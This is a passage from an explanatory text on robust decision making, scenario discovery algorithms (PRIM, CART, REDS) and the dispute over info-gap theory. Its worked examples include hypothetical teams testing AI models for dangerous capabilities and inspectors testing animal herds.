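| B | 12 (4) | 8 (2) | 4 (1) | 2 (3) | 6.5 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 5 (11) | 5 (5) | 5 (0) | 5 (0) | 5 | 5 | 11 |

Three people can use the same table, make no mistakes, and still choose different plans. Someone who gives the four futures equal weight chooses A, which has the highest average. Someone who wants the best worst case chooses C, whose worst result is 5. Someone who wants to minimize their largest regret chooses B.

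The worst-case rule ignores how much a plan gives up when things go well. C scores 11 less than A in Future 1, and the rule would still select C if the gap were 11,000. Regret includes that loss. It also doesn't penalize a plan for a future in which every plan does badly, so it suits problems where some futures are terrible whatever anyone does.

Another approach is *satisficing*, which means setting a level that is good enough and preferring the plan that reaches it in the most futures. If 4 is good enough, C succeeds in all four futures, B in three and A in two. If the parties need at least 8, A and B each succeed in two and C never does. Because the threshold can change the ranking this much, the parties should base it on what they need and set it before they see which plan would come first. RDM analysts often combine satisficing with regret by counting the futures in which a plan's regret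 stays below some limit. With a limit of 3, B passes in three futures, and A and C each pass in two.

A drawback of counting futures is that it treats every future in the sample as equally important. If the analysts happened to include ten slight variations on Future 1, A would look much better.

An odder weakness of regret is that it depends on which other plans are being compared. Suppose someone withdraws C, which nobody using this rule would choose because it has the largest regret of all. The best available payoff then falls from 5 to 4 in Future 3 and from 5 to 2 in Future 4. A's largest regret is now 3, while B's is still 4, so the rule switches from B to A. Many decision theorists regard this as a serious flaw, because removing a rejected option shouldn't change the choice between the others. It also lets people influence the result by proposing plans they don't want. Analysts can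 guard against this by repeating the comparison with different sets of plans and reporting any change in the winner.

For these reasons, RDM analysts often show the trade-off without declaring a winner. Suppose Futures 1 and 2 are mild, Futures 3 and 4 are harsh, and the two futures within each pair are equally likely. A then pays 13 on average in the mild futures and 0.5 in the harsh ones, B pays 10 and 3, and C always pays 5. If *p* is the chance of a mild future, A and B are equally good when

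13*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*),

which gives a *p* of about 45%. The same calculation for B and C gives about 29%. These are break-even probabilities, the points at which two plans are equally good. C is best below 29%, B is best between 29% and 45%, and A is best above that.

Two experts who put the chance of a mild future at 50% and 90% should both choose A on this measure, while two who put it at 40% and 50% should make different choices, even though their estimates are much closer. A group that tried to agree on a probability first might spend weeks debating whether the chance is 50% or 90%, which makes no difference to the decision.

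The parties can also look for a fourth plan. Suppose Plan D starts out as A and switches to C when a signpost shows that one of the harsh futures is arriving. Monitoring the signpost takes resources, and the switch comes too late to get all of C's payoff, so D's payoffs are 14, 9, 3 and 3. Its average is 7.25, better than A's, and its largest regret is only 2, though C still has the better worst case. Results like this are why RDM studies often recommend *adaptive* plans, which change course according to rules set in advance. But D's advantage depends on the signpost. If a false alarm in Future 1 makes the team switch, it loses most of A's payoff. If the warning comes too late, D works like A but uses extra resources on monitoring.

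### Taxes, subsidies and 1,611 futures

In an early application of these ideas, *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should subsidise low-emission energy as well as tax carbon. Standard economic theory favours the tax alone if markets work properly. But a subsidy may be worth its cost if early buyers benefit others, by lowering prices as production grows and by showing potential buyers how well the technology works. The size of those benefits was disputed and unlikely to be settled soon.

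They built an *agent-based model*, which simulates many individual decision-makers and adds up the results. Each agent was a producer that used energy and chose between high-emission technologies such as coal, medium-emission ones such as natural gas, and low-emission ones such as renewables or new nuclear plants. The agents differed in how they weighed cost against performance and in how much they disliked risk. They learned about a new technology from their own experience and from other agents who had used it, so each adoption could make further adoption more likely.

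The model had more than 40 parameters, and Robalino and Lempert could not give most of the important ones a firm value. They set plausible ranges from published research and rejected any combination of values that contradicted the evidence. A combination had to reproduce the energy market shares and emissions of 1995. It also could not let a new technology grow from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years. Even 20 years would have been faster than any energy technology had managed. To find combinations that passed, they used a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps its better candidates and recombines them to make new ones.

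The search produced 1,611 plausible futures. Yearly emissions in the 21st century ranged from about one billion tons to more than 30 billion, although every future had to be consistent with the same present. This is a good reason not to treat a model's fit to past data as evidence that it can forecast. The constraints still excluded some combinations, such as very rapid learning together with very rapid falls in cost.

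Robalino and Lempert compared a tax alone, a subsidy alone and a combination of the two. All three could change course:

- The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, though never above the estimated cost of the emissions. If the world economy began to shrink, the tax dropped back to $100 and started rising again.
- The subsidy paid 40% of the cost of low-emission technologies. It ended permanently once they had more than half the market, or if they had failed to reach 20% after 15 years.

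Economic growth and market share were therefore the signposts. The rule about recessions allowed for political pressure, since a government might be forced to cut the tax anyway. The subsidy rule was more optimistic because it assumed that a government would admit failure after 15 years and stop paying, which may be hard once an industry depends on the money.

Comparing the plans over every combination of 40 parameters was impractical, and nobody could have interpreted the results. Robalino and Lempert first statistically analyzed the 1,611 futures to see what determined whether low-emission technologies would have more than 20% of the market in 2045. They picked out four factors: how quickly costs fell with use, how quickly agents learned from one another, how much they disliked risk, and how much their preferences differed. To these they added the damage from climate change. They then ran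 the plans over a grid of values for these five factors, holding everything else at its average, and calculated each plan's regret in terms of world economic output from 1995 to 2045.

The tax alone did best under textbook economic assumptions, where agents are much alike, learn little from each other, and don't bring costs down by buying. In most other conditions, combining the tax with a subsidy did better and also made economic output less variable. The researchers found no case in which a subsidy alone was a sensible response to climate change.

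When agents cared little about risk, the subsidy was cheap because the technology was already spreading. When they strongly disliked risk, the subsidy was expensive but could get a stalled technology moving. Between these extremes, the tax alone looked better, which an analyst who tested only the extremes would have missed.

Robalino and Lempert then asked how likely the benefits of early adoption would have to be for a government to prefer the combination. They found odds of about 1 to 2, which normally means a one-in-three chance. An optimist about new technology and a moderate sceptic could therefore support the same policy. A convinced sceptic, who put the chance at 10%, would still prefer the tax, and nothing in the analysis would show that this was unreasonable. Robalino and Lempert needed outside evidence to argue that the real chance was high enough. They pointed out that the combination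 could be worthwhile even if use lowered costs only about a sixth as strongly as other researchers had estimated for gas turbines. They had much less evidence about learning, and conceded that their model of agents asking one another at random was almost certainly a poor match for real business networks.

As a final check, they used a genetic algorithm to search the full range of parameters, including those they had held at their averages, for futures in which the tax alone did better than the combination. It examined about 5,000 points. Most of the exceptions it found fitted the pattern they already knew, with agents who learned nothing, or who learned little and all had the same preferences. The search also found one new exception, in which energy costs had no effect on economic growth. In some other futures, chance made the results vary so much that they couldn't tell which plan was better.

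The search for counter-examples is one of the most useful parts of RDM, because people who have spent months on a recommendation are unlikely to look hard for reasons to abandon it. But the algorithm could search only within the model it was given. In earlier work, Robalino and Lempert had made climate damage depend on each year's emissions instead of on the carbon dioxide accumulated in the atmosphere, and the combination had performed less well. No search over the 40 parameters could have revealed that, because it could not change the formula for damage.

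## How does scenario discovery find the conditions in which a plan fails?

Scenario discovery is the step of robust decision making that uses a few simple conditions to describe when a plan fails. It starts from a table of runs, each marked pass or fail. Useful conditions hold in most of the failures and few of the passes.

RAND researchers developed the approach in the early 2000s as an alternative to writing scenarios by hand. In a traditional scenario exercise, people choose the forces they think matter most, write a story about each combination, and then ask how a plan would fare. Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, reversed this order in a study of water management in California. They ran simulation models many times, used statistics to find the cases that mattered most to the choices facing decision-makers, and based their narrative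 scenarios on those cases. A scenario found this way is included because it bears on the decision, which may not be true of the most memorable story from a workshop.

Suppose a team tests each new AI model for one dangerous capability before release. It builds a simple simulation of its testing plan with ten uncertain factors. One is how much training after the test improves the model, from 0% to 100%. Another is how much of the model's real ability the testers draw out, from 20% to 100%. A run counts as a failure if the released model has the dangerous capability and the team didn't find it. The team runs the simulation 1,000 times, with values spread evenly over the factors' ranges, and the plan fails in 200 runs. That 20% is the base rate, the share of failures expected in a random sample of runs.

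### Peeling away the passes

Most analysts use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999 for finding patterns in any kind of data. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2019) describes its steps.

PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. A box is a set of ranges, one for each factor. At each step, PRIM can remove a thin slice of runs, usually 5%, from the bottom or top of any factor's range. With the team's ten factors, the first step has 20 possible slices of 50 runs each. PRIM removes the slice that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs, then repeats the step on those runs.

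Suppose the 50 runs with the least improvement after the test contain only one failure. Removing them leaves 199 failures in 950 runs, which raises the share of failures from 20% to 20.9%. If a factor had no effect on failure, a slice of 50 runs along it would contain about ten failures, and removing the slice would leave the share at 20%. PRIM therefore tends to cut only along the factors that affect failure.

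PRIM is "patient" because each cut is small. It takes about 37 peels to get from 1,000 runs to 150, so one bad cut does little damage, and later cuts can use a different factor. PRIM stops peeling when the box would contain too few runs to judge. It can then paste thin slices back on, as long as the share of failures doesn't fall.

### Picking a box from the curve

PRIM keeps every box it makes along the way, and the analyst chooses among them. Analysts judge a box by its *coverage*, its *density* and its *interpretability*. The first two are simple fractions:

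coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

Machine-learning researchers call these measures recall and precision. The table shows four boxes that the team might get from its 1,000 runs.

| Conditions that define the box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
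| Model improves by more than 60% after the test | 400 | 180 | 90% | 45% |
| As above, and testers draw out less than half its ability | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |
| As above, and users' own software tools add a lot to its ability | 60 | 57 | 28.5% | 95% |

The 150-run box holds 120 of the 200 failures, so its coverage is 60%. Of the runs inside it, 80% fail, which is four times the base rate. The team spread its runs evenly rather than according to how likely each future is, so the 80% is not the chance that the plan will fail if those conditions arise.

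Interpretability is harder to measure. Analysts usually count the conditions that define a box, but ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) note in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* that there is little agreement on what makes a result interpretable. They cite the scenario planner Peter Schwartz's advice to use no more than three or four scenarios, each built on two or three uncertainties.

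No box is best on every measure. A team deciding when to delay a release might want the 95% box, since a false alarm would delay the release needlessly. If the team only wanted to know what to monitor, the 400-run box would be more useful, because its one condition covers nearly all the failures. Lempert (2020) describes scenario discovery as a link between quantitative analysis and human insight, in which the algorithm produces many alternative clusters and the user chooses among them. Lempert and his colleague Benjamin Bryant presented this approach in a 2010 paper. Bryant later shared the paper's data, and EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* uses them as a worked example, so newcomers can practise on a published case.

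PRIM optimizes only density as it peels. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, objected that this reduces a problem with three goals to one and leaves the analyst to recover the other two afterwards. An algorithm that optimized all three at once could find trade-offs that PRIM misses. When Kwakkel tried this, however, the results were only slightly better than those from an improved use of PRIM.

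### The 80 failures outside the box

If the team adopts the 150-run box as its scenario, 80 failures remain among the other 850 runs. A planner who treated everything outside the box as safe would be wrong in about 9% of those runs.

The table shows where most of these failures are. The 400-run box contains 180 failures, and 120 of those are also in the 150-run box. The other 60 are in the 250 runs where the model improves a lot but testers draw out at least half of its ability. The plan fails in 24% of those runs, which is still above the base rate. If the team responded to its scenario by training better testers, it would avoid the worst conditions but would still have a serious problem whenever models improved quickly after a test.

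Analysts can look for a pattern in the missed failures by setting the first box aside and running PRIM again on the remaining 850 runs. Suppose it finds a second box of 50 runs with 40 failures, where the model improves a lot and users' tools add a lot to its ability. The two boxes together contain 160 failures in 200 runs, so coverage rises to 80% and density stays at 80%, but analysts now have a second scenario to explain.

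That leaves 40 failures scattered among 800 runs. They may come from chance events in the simulation or from combinations of many factors. No short description would fit them, so the team can't choose a signpost for them. It could still take precautions that don't depend on the cause, such as keeping the ability to withdraw a model after release.

A pass-or-fail mark also doesn't record how bad each failure is. If the worst outcome is one of the 40 scattered failures, neither box will contain it. To avoid missing it, the team can read the worst of the runs outside the boxes one by one, or repeat the search with a definition of failure that only catastrophes meet.

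### Trees, and failures that don't fit a box

The main alternative to PRIM is *classification and regression trees* (CART), which Leo Breiman and other statisticians published in 1984. CART divides the whole space into separate regions and labels each one. It looks for the factor and cut-off that best separate passes from failures, splits the runs in two at that cut-off, and then splits each part again.

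To compare possible splits, CART typically uses a measure called Gini impurity. For a group in which a share *p* of the runs fail, this is

2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is roughly the chance that two runs picked at random have different results. For all 1,000 of the team's runs it is 0.32. Splitting them where the model improves by 60% gives one group of 600 runs with 20 failures and another of 400 with 180. The average impurity, weighted by the size of the groups, falls to about 0.24.

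CART needs less supervision than PRIM, and it describes the passes as well as the failures. But it picks the best split at each step, regardless of how the splits will fit together. Lempert and other RAND researchers compared the two methods in 2008 on four simple geometric shapes, in three and ten dimensions, and found that CART tended to produce too many boxes.

Both methods normally set limits on one factor at a time, so their regions have sides parallel to the axes. Failures often have a different shape, especially when more of one factor can make up for less of another. Suppose two factors each range from 0 to 1, and a plan fails whenever they add up to more than 1.4. The failures fill a triangle in one corner of a square. The largest box that contains only failures covers half of the triangle, while the smallest box that contains the whole triangle is half passes. A compromise box,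 with both factors above 0.6, has coverage of about 78% and density of about 88%. Running the model more often won't improve these figures, because the shape of the box limits them.

Some researchers have therefore tried slanting limits. A version called PCA-PRIM rotates the data before peeling, and other methods let a tree cut at an angle. The resulting rules can be hard to use. For example, ter Horst and colleagues give the illustrative condition 0.6 × GDP growth − 0.4 × fuel price + 1.2 × investment risk ≤ 2.5, which few officials could check or explain.

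They also tested whether slanting cuts are worth this drawback. They generated 10,000 points for each of two flat shapes, a rectangle turned by 45 degrees and a barbell made of two discs joined by a bar. Because real simulations rarely have sharp boundaries, they marked some points just outside each shape as inside. Then they applied PRIM, CART and HHCART(D), a variant of CART that can cut at an angle.

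| Shape | Algorithm | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Turned rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Turned rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

The slanting cuts helped surprisingly little. HHCART(D) never found the four simple lines of the rectangle, and it needed four slanting conditions to describe its single region for the barbell. The researchers concluded that PRIM still appears to be the best choice for scenario discovery.

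PRIM's scores are not clearly better than CART's, though. CART had higher density on the rectangle and higher coverage on the barbell. The case for PRIM is that it produces fewer regions and lets the analyst choose a box, and the researchers chose PRIM's boxes by hand. They describe CART as offering a single fixed result, but Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* that users can choose among trees pruned to different sizes. Ten thousand points is also a lot for a problem with two factors.

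### Too few runs, and boxes that move

Real studies usually have more factors and may have far fewer runs, especially if each run takes hours. One rough guide to whether there are enough is

*J* = *n*^(1/*k*),

where *n* is the number of runs and *k* the number of factors. *J* is the number of values per factor that a complete grid of the same size could include. Torres Lahoz and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of between 1.5 and 3, which they acknowledge is a subjective judgment. With 1,000 runs, *J* is about 4 for five factors but only 1.4 for twenty. Raising it to 3 for twenty factors would take about 3.5 billion runs.

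Fortunately, a few factors often determine most of a model's behaviour, so analysts don't have to fill the whole space. But PRIM has to discover which factors those are, and a small sample can mislead it. With 400 runs, a 5% slice contains 20. If the true share of failures in that part of the space is 8%, the standard error of the share in the slice is

√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 20) ≈ 6 percentage points.

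The slice could easily contain no failures, or three. PRIM compares many such slices and removes the one that looks safest, but that slice may look safe only by chance.

Arzamasov and Böhm show this happening in an example with 100 runs and five factors. Only two factors mattered, and failures occurred only when the first was above 0.6 and the second above 0.8. The sample included nine real failures and one pass wrongly marked as a failure. PRIM set limits on two factors that had no effect. It also had to stop once its box had shrunk to 20 runs, so at most nine of the runs in the final box (45%) could be real failures.

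A planner who saw only that box might start monitoring something irrelevant. Bryant and Lempert added a statistical test to PRIM for removing conditions that contribute too little. They called its result a "quasi p-value". The qualifier matters because PRIM has already searched the same runs for the conditions that look best, which makes an ordinary significance test too easy to pass.

Another check is to draw a fresh sample and see whether the box moves. Arzamasov and Böhm did this 50 times for each of 33 test problems (32 mathematical functions and one simulation of an electricity grid). With 400 runs, the volume shared by two of PRIM's boxes averaged only 43% of the volume they covered together. With 1,600 runs, the average was 47%. So if PRIM finds that a plan fails when a model improves by "more than 60%", the team shouldn't treat 60% as a precise threshold, or use it as a signpost without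 checking it on other samples.

Their remedy was to put another algorithm between the simulation and PRIM. They called the method Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios, and a later version of their paper is titled *REDS* (2019) after it. The analyst trains a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the simulation runs. The forest then predicts pass or fail for 100,000 new combinations of factors, which takes far less computing than simulating them, and PRIM searches the predictions. The planner only has to read the resulting box, so it doesn't matter that the forest would be too complicated to read.

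With 400 real runs, the average density of the final boxes rose from 81% with PRIM alone to 91% with REDS, and the overlap between samples rose from 43% to 53%. In the 19 problems where some factors had no effect, PRIM alone set limits on an average of 2.8 irrelevant factors, compared with 0.1 for REDS. REDS did about as well with 400 runs as PRIM did with 1,600.

These are large gains, though with an overlap of 53% the boxes still move a lot. The method also depends on the forest. If none of the real runs landed in a small pocket of failures, the forest will probably predict passes there, and making 100,000 predictions won't correct the error. Stability was harder to achieve in the electricity simulation. With few runs, the boxes from REDS overlapped less than PRIM's, and they overlapped more only above 800 runs. This was partly because REDS tended to find smaller boxes, which overlap less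 easily. High overlap doesn't by itself make boxes useful, since an algorithm that always returned the whole space would score 100% without showing a planner where the plan fails.

### Choosing the next run

Analysts can also reduce the number of runs by choosing them one at a time. Most studies choose all their runs in advance, often by *Latin hypercube sampling*, which divides each factor's range into as many equal intervals as there are runs and takes one value from each. This covers every factor's range evenly, but many of the runs test conditions where the result is never in doubt.

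Torres Lahoz and colleagues tried an adaptive approach to study whether more vegetation would reduce stress among people in Copenhagen. They combined detailed data on the city with a model for predicting stress, which was based on an outdoor experiment in Lisbon that recorded people's emotional responses. More greenery generally went with less stress, but dense building, crowding and personality traits such as extraversion could weaken the effect.

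Their procedure starts with an ordinary sample and uses PRIM to find a first box. It then picks a new point on the border of the box or inside it, adds the result to the data, and finds the box again. To save time, it uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the result at an untried point mainly from the results at nearby points. The procedure places the extra runs where they can help determine whether a limit belongs at 50% or 60%, the kind of detail that varied so much between samples in Arzamasov and Böhm's tests.

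An algorithm that keeps sampling around the first box may never find a second group of failures elsewhere. The extra runs also distort coverage and density, because the sample no longer represents the whole space evenly. Analysts can deal with both problems by holding back some runs, spread evenly over the full ranges, and calculating coverage and density only from those. If the held-back runs include a cluster of failures far from the box, the search needs to start again there.

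## What does info-gap theory measure, and is it sound?

Info-gap theory starts from the planners' best estimate of the future and measures how far reality can depart from it before a plan's result becomes unacceptable. Scenario discovery, by contrast, searches a whole space of futures for the ones in which a plan fails. Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for people whose information is severely deficient, as he explained in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (2001). Ecologists adopted it enthusiastically, and some of them soon argued bitterly with a mathematician who thought it worthless.

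### An estimate, widening sets and a minimum result

Besides a model of how plans perform, an info-gap analysis needs three things:

- a best estimate, *ũ*, of an uncertain quantity *u*
- a family of sets, U(α, *ũ*), that widen around the estimate as α grows
- a minimum acceptable result, *r*.

The number α, which Ben-Haim calls the *horizon of uncertainty*, is the largest error that a set allows for. When α is zero, the set must contain only the estimate, and the set for any larger α must contain the sets for all smaller ones. Otherwise, planners can choose whatever sets suit their problem. For example, *Robust Satisficing Decision Making for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Complex Missions under Severe Uncertainty* measures errors as fractions of the estimate, so the set for an α of 0.2 contains everything within 20% of the estimate.

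If R(*q*, *u*) is the result of plan *q* when the uncertain quantity is *u*, the plan's *robustness* is

α̂(*q*, *r*) = the largest α for which the minimum of R(*q*, *u*) over U(α, *ũ*) is at least *r*.

Planners widen the set until it is about to include a value of *u* at which the plan falls short, and record the set's width as the plan's robustness. They prefer the plan with the higher robustness. They don't have to say how large the error will be.

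### Two plans whose order reverses

Suppose a testing team has two plans that both rely on outside specialists. Plan A produces 12 units of benefit and uses six hours of specialist time, while plan B produces 7 units and uses two hours. The uncertain quantity *u* is the price of an hour in the same units, so the net benefit is 12 − 6*u* for A and 7 − 2*u* for B. The team's best estimate of *u* is 1, and its uncertainty sets are |*u* − 1| ≤ α.

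At the estimated price, A pays 6 and B pays 5. Both plans do worse as the price rises, so the worst price in each set is 1 + α. A's worst result is therefore 6 − 6α and B's is 5 − 2α. Setting each equal to the required result *r* gives

robustness of A = (6 − *r*)/6

robustness of B = (5 − *r*)/2.

| Required result | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | More robust plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | Fails even at the estimate | A |
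| 5 | 0.17 | 0 | A |
| 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Tie |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 | B |

The team should choose A if it needs more than 4.5 units and B if it can accept less. A team that chooses A for its better forecast and counts on getting the full 6 units has no protection against a higher price.

Ben-Haim and his colleagues often find curves that cross like this. In slides from Technion (2016), the choice is between an innovative system and an established one whose performance is less uncertain. The innovative system is preferable if recovery has to be fast, and the established one if a slower recovery is acceptable.

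Errors can also be lucky, and Ben-Haim has a second measure for those. A plan's *opportuneness* is the smallest error that would make a much better result, *w*, possible:

β̂(*q*, *w*) = the smallest α for which the maximum of R(*q*, *u*) over U(α, *ũ*) is at least *w*.

A lower number is better here, because the plan then needs less luck. For a result of 9, A needs an error of 0.5, which would halve the price. B can't reach 9 at all, since its result would be only 7 even if specialists worked for nothing. So a team that needs 3 and hopes for 9 must choose between B's greater robustness and A's chance of a windfall. Ben-Haim expects most designers to concentrate on robustness, because they are usually, and rightly, averse to risk.

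### How many animals to test

The required result can also determine how much testing to do. Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, considered how many animals inspectors should test from an imported herd of 250. Their problem resembles an AI testing team's, because each test costs far less than the losses from an undetected danger, and nobody has good figures for how common the danger is.

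In Troffaes and Gosling's example, testing ten animals costs 81,000 units. A positive result means destroying the herd, which costs 100,000, and letting a diseased animal through costs 10 million. The uncertain quantity is the chance that any one animal is infected. They knew only that it was very small, so they started their sets at zero and widened them upwards.

| Largest acceptable expected loss | Animals to test | Highest infection rate at which the loss stays acceptable |
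|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.021% |
| 1 million | 4 | 0.043% |
| 2 million | 6 | 0.091% |
| 3 million | 10 | 0.148% |
| 4 million | 13 | 0.216% |

In the table, inspectors test more animals when they accept a larger loss. Accepting a larger loss lets them prepare for higher infection rates, and at those rates an extra test is more likely to find an infection.

High robustness doesn't mean the tests work well. At an infection rate of 0.148%, there is about a 31% chance that the herd contains at least one infected animal, and a sample of ten out of 250 would usually miss it. Most of the 3 million is the expected cost of outbreaks that the tests don't prevent. Inspectors who found that cost intolerable would need a cheaper test, not just a different sample size.

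### Measuring distance from a guess

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006 and calls it "voodoo decision-making". In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), he gave his own answers to a list of common questions that Ben-Haim had already answered, and concluded that the theory is fundamentally flawed.

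He starts from a much older measure, the *stability radius*, which dates from about 1960. It is the size of the largest region around a chosen value within which a system stays stable. Engineers use this measure to find out whether small disturbances will destabilize the system. If "stable" means that a plan's result is at least *r*, the stability radius equals Ben-Haim's robustness.

Sniedovich's main objection is that a stability radius is *local*, meaning that it depends only on the distance from the best guess to the nearest failure. Suppose a motor might run at any speed from 0 to 10, and an engineer's best guess is 1. A stiff mount is safe only between 0.5 and 1.5, while a flexible mount fails only between 1.3 and 1.4. The stiff mount has a robustness of 0.5 and the flexible mount 0.3. An info-gap analyst would therefore choose the stiff mount, even though it fails across 90% of the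 range and the flexible one fails across 1%.

If the estimate had been 5, the stiff mount would have failed at that value, and the flexible mount would have had a robustness of 3.6. So the choice depends heavily on an estimate that may be little better than a guess in the cases for which Ben-Haim recommends his theory. Sniedovich calls the rest of the range a "No Man's Land" because nothing that happens there can affect the result.

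Ben-Haim (2010), in *Frequently Asked Questions about info-gap decision theory*, replies that the analysis isn't local, because an info-gap model is a family of sets that usually expands without limit. He also denies that the analysis treats the estimate as correct. A planner uses it to find how wrong the estimate can be before the plan stops giving an adequate result.

The first reply doesn't work because the calculation stops at the nearest failure, even if the sets expand forever. The stiff mount would have the same robustness if the motor's speed could reach 10 million. His second reply is better, because an engineer who has already chosen the stiff mount would want to know that it fails if the speed is off by more than 0.5. But this doesn't show that the stiff mount was a better choice than the flexible one.

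### The dispute over maximin

Sniedovich also argues that info-gap is a special case of *maximin*, the rule of choosing the plan whose worst result is best. The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin in the 1940s. In Sniedovich's proof, the planner picks a plan and an α, and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst *u* in the set that α defines. The planner scores α if the result is still at least *r*, and minus infinity if it isn't. With plan B and a required result of 3, an α of 1 scores 1, while an α of 1.01 scores minus infinity. The best possible score for a given plan is therefore that plan's robustness.

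Ben-Haim agrees that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin one by assuming the planner had a suitable horizon in mind, but he denies that the two strategies lead to the same choices. Suppose the testing team knows the price of specialist time won't rise above 1.5. A's worst result is then 3 and B's is 4, so maximin selects B. But if the team needs 4.8, A has a robustness of 0.2 and B only 0.1, so info-gap selects A. Neither plan can guarantee 4.8, but A provides it at more of the possible prices. Choosing A makes sense only if 3 is no worse for the team than 4, since both fall short.

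Sniedovich and Ben-Haim are both right, because Sniedovich applies maximin to α, while Ben-Haim applies it to the plan's result. Some ecologists who use info-gap have accepted its connection to maximin. Wintle and colleagues, quoted in another of Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), write that info-gap "generalizes the maximin strategy" by finding the worst outcome at each horizon in turn.

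Troffaes and Gosling showed that, under fairly mild conditions, the info-gap choice for a given acceptable loss is also the choice with the smallest worst-case expected loss over a matching range. In the herd example, inspectors who want the smallest worst-case expected loss for infection rates up to 0.148% should also test ten animals.

Troffaes and Gosling give two examples in which info-gap and maximin rank plans differently. In the first, two plans have acceptable losses up to the same horizon, beyond which both losses jump above the limit. Info-gap ranks the plans equally, even though one plan's loss is always one unit lower, and maximin selects that plan. In the second, both plans have a worst-case loss of zero over the range that the planner considers, so maximin ranks them equally. Info-gap selects the plan whose loss would stay at zero over a range twice as wide. They think any reasonable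 person would prefer maximin's choice in the first case and info-gap's in the second.

Info-gap is a form of maximin, which undermines claims that the theory is radically new but doesn't make it a bad method. Planners can use existing maximin algorithms to calculate robustness, as Ben-Haim himself points out. Info-gap also has a practical advantage over worst-case ranking, because nobody has to name the worst outcome. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB with HIV-prevalence and epidemiological uncertainty* makes this case for tuberculosis policy, where even typical scenarios are poorly understood and planners have little hope of describing the worst.

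### Robustness and the chance of success

A planner would have a good reason to maximize robustness if doing so also maximized the chance of success. Ben-Haim has proved several *proxy theorems*, which show that, under particular conditions, making a plan more robust cannot lower its probability of an acceptable result. Under those conditions, a planner can maximize the chance of success without knowing what that chance is.

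Similarly, if the team requires 3, plan A succeeds at any price up to 1.5 and plan B at any price up to 2. B succeeds whenever A does, so its chance of success is at least as high, whatever the probabilities of different prices. A poor estimate of the price doesn't affect the choice either. If the team had estimated 1.2, each plan's robustness would have been 0.2 lower, and B's would still have been higher than A's.

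The theorems are less useful because their conditions are uncommon. Plans A and B meet them, since there is only one uncertain quantity and raising it always makes things worse. The motor mounts fail the second condition. If every speed were equally likely, the stiff mount would have a 10% chance of success and the flexible one a 99% chance. Sniedovich accepts that robustness can track the chance of success in simple one-dimensional cases but expects this to be rare otherwise. Most AI threats involve several uncertain quantities, and he quotes a 2009 doctoral thesis by Lior Davidovitch, from Ben-Haim's own department, which found that strong proxy theorems should be "very rare" in such cases.

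The mathematical claims about maximin and the stability radius are correct. The locality of the calculation is also a mathematical fact, but its importance depends on the use. Locality does no harm when a plan simply gets worse as one quantity rises, but it can lead planners to the wrong choice when the estimate is poor and failures could lie in any direction.

### What users and reviewers found

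*Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (Hayes, Barry and colleagues, 2013) reviewed how ecologists had used the method. It raised four concerns: the method's sensitivity to the initial estimate, its local analysis, the arbitrary way users defined the sets of errors, and users' habit of adding judgments about plausibility along the way. The paper advised ecologists not to use info-gap by default when uncertainty is severe.

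They also noticed that ecologists who chose info-gap because they knew so little applied it almost entirely to uncertain numbers within a model. The ecologists typically ignored the possibility that the model itself was wrong, or that errors in several numbers were connected, which could matter just as much. If two biologists disagree about whether a novice trying to grow a pathogen mainly lacks written advice or bench skill, widening the range around one number in one biologist's model won't capture their disagreement.

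The ecologist Mark Burgman defended a more modest use of info-gap. Sniedovich (2008), in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, quotes his argument that at some point someone has to buy the nature reserve or build the fence. At that point, however they reached the decision, they want to know how far they can depart from the estimate before the plan fails. Sniedovich answered that he knew of no published ecological study that used the method this way, and that the studies claimed to find robust decisions under severe uncertainty. His criticism of the studies is fair, but info-gap is still a sensible check on a plan that people have already chosen for other reasons.

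The theory puzzled statisticians who came across it. In *What is Info-Gap Theory?*, Gelman (2009) published a letter from David Fox, an environmental statistician who had used info-gap in his own papers and now suspected that it was an old method under a new name. Gelman replied that he couldn't see the point of it, although he had not tried hard enough to judge the theory. Radford Neal, another statistician, wondered in the comments whether info-gap has any way to reveal a mistake. Someone who states several related probabilities may find that they contradict one another and so learn that at least one is wrong, but someone who chooses an odd family of sets may get no such warning.

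### What an AI testing team would need

To use info-gap, a testing team would need a best estimate that it can defend. It might have one for how much a model improves after testing, if it has measured this for several earlier models. It is much less likely to have one for the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. When experts' probabilities run from 0.0001% to 1%, many of them will reject any estimate the team chooses, and a plan's robustness will depend on whose figure the team used.

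The team would also need a meaningful way to measure distance from the estimate, which is harder when plans are vulnerable to different errors. *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011), which applies info-gap to cleaning up pollution, notes that the theory puts few constraints on the choice of sets, which depends on the problem.

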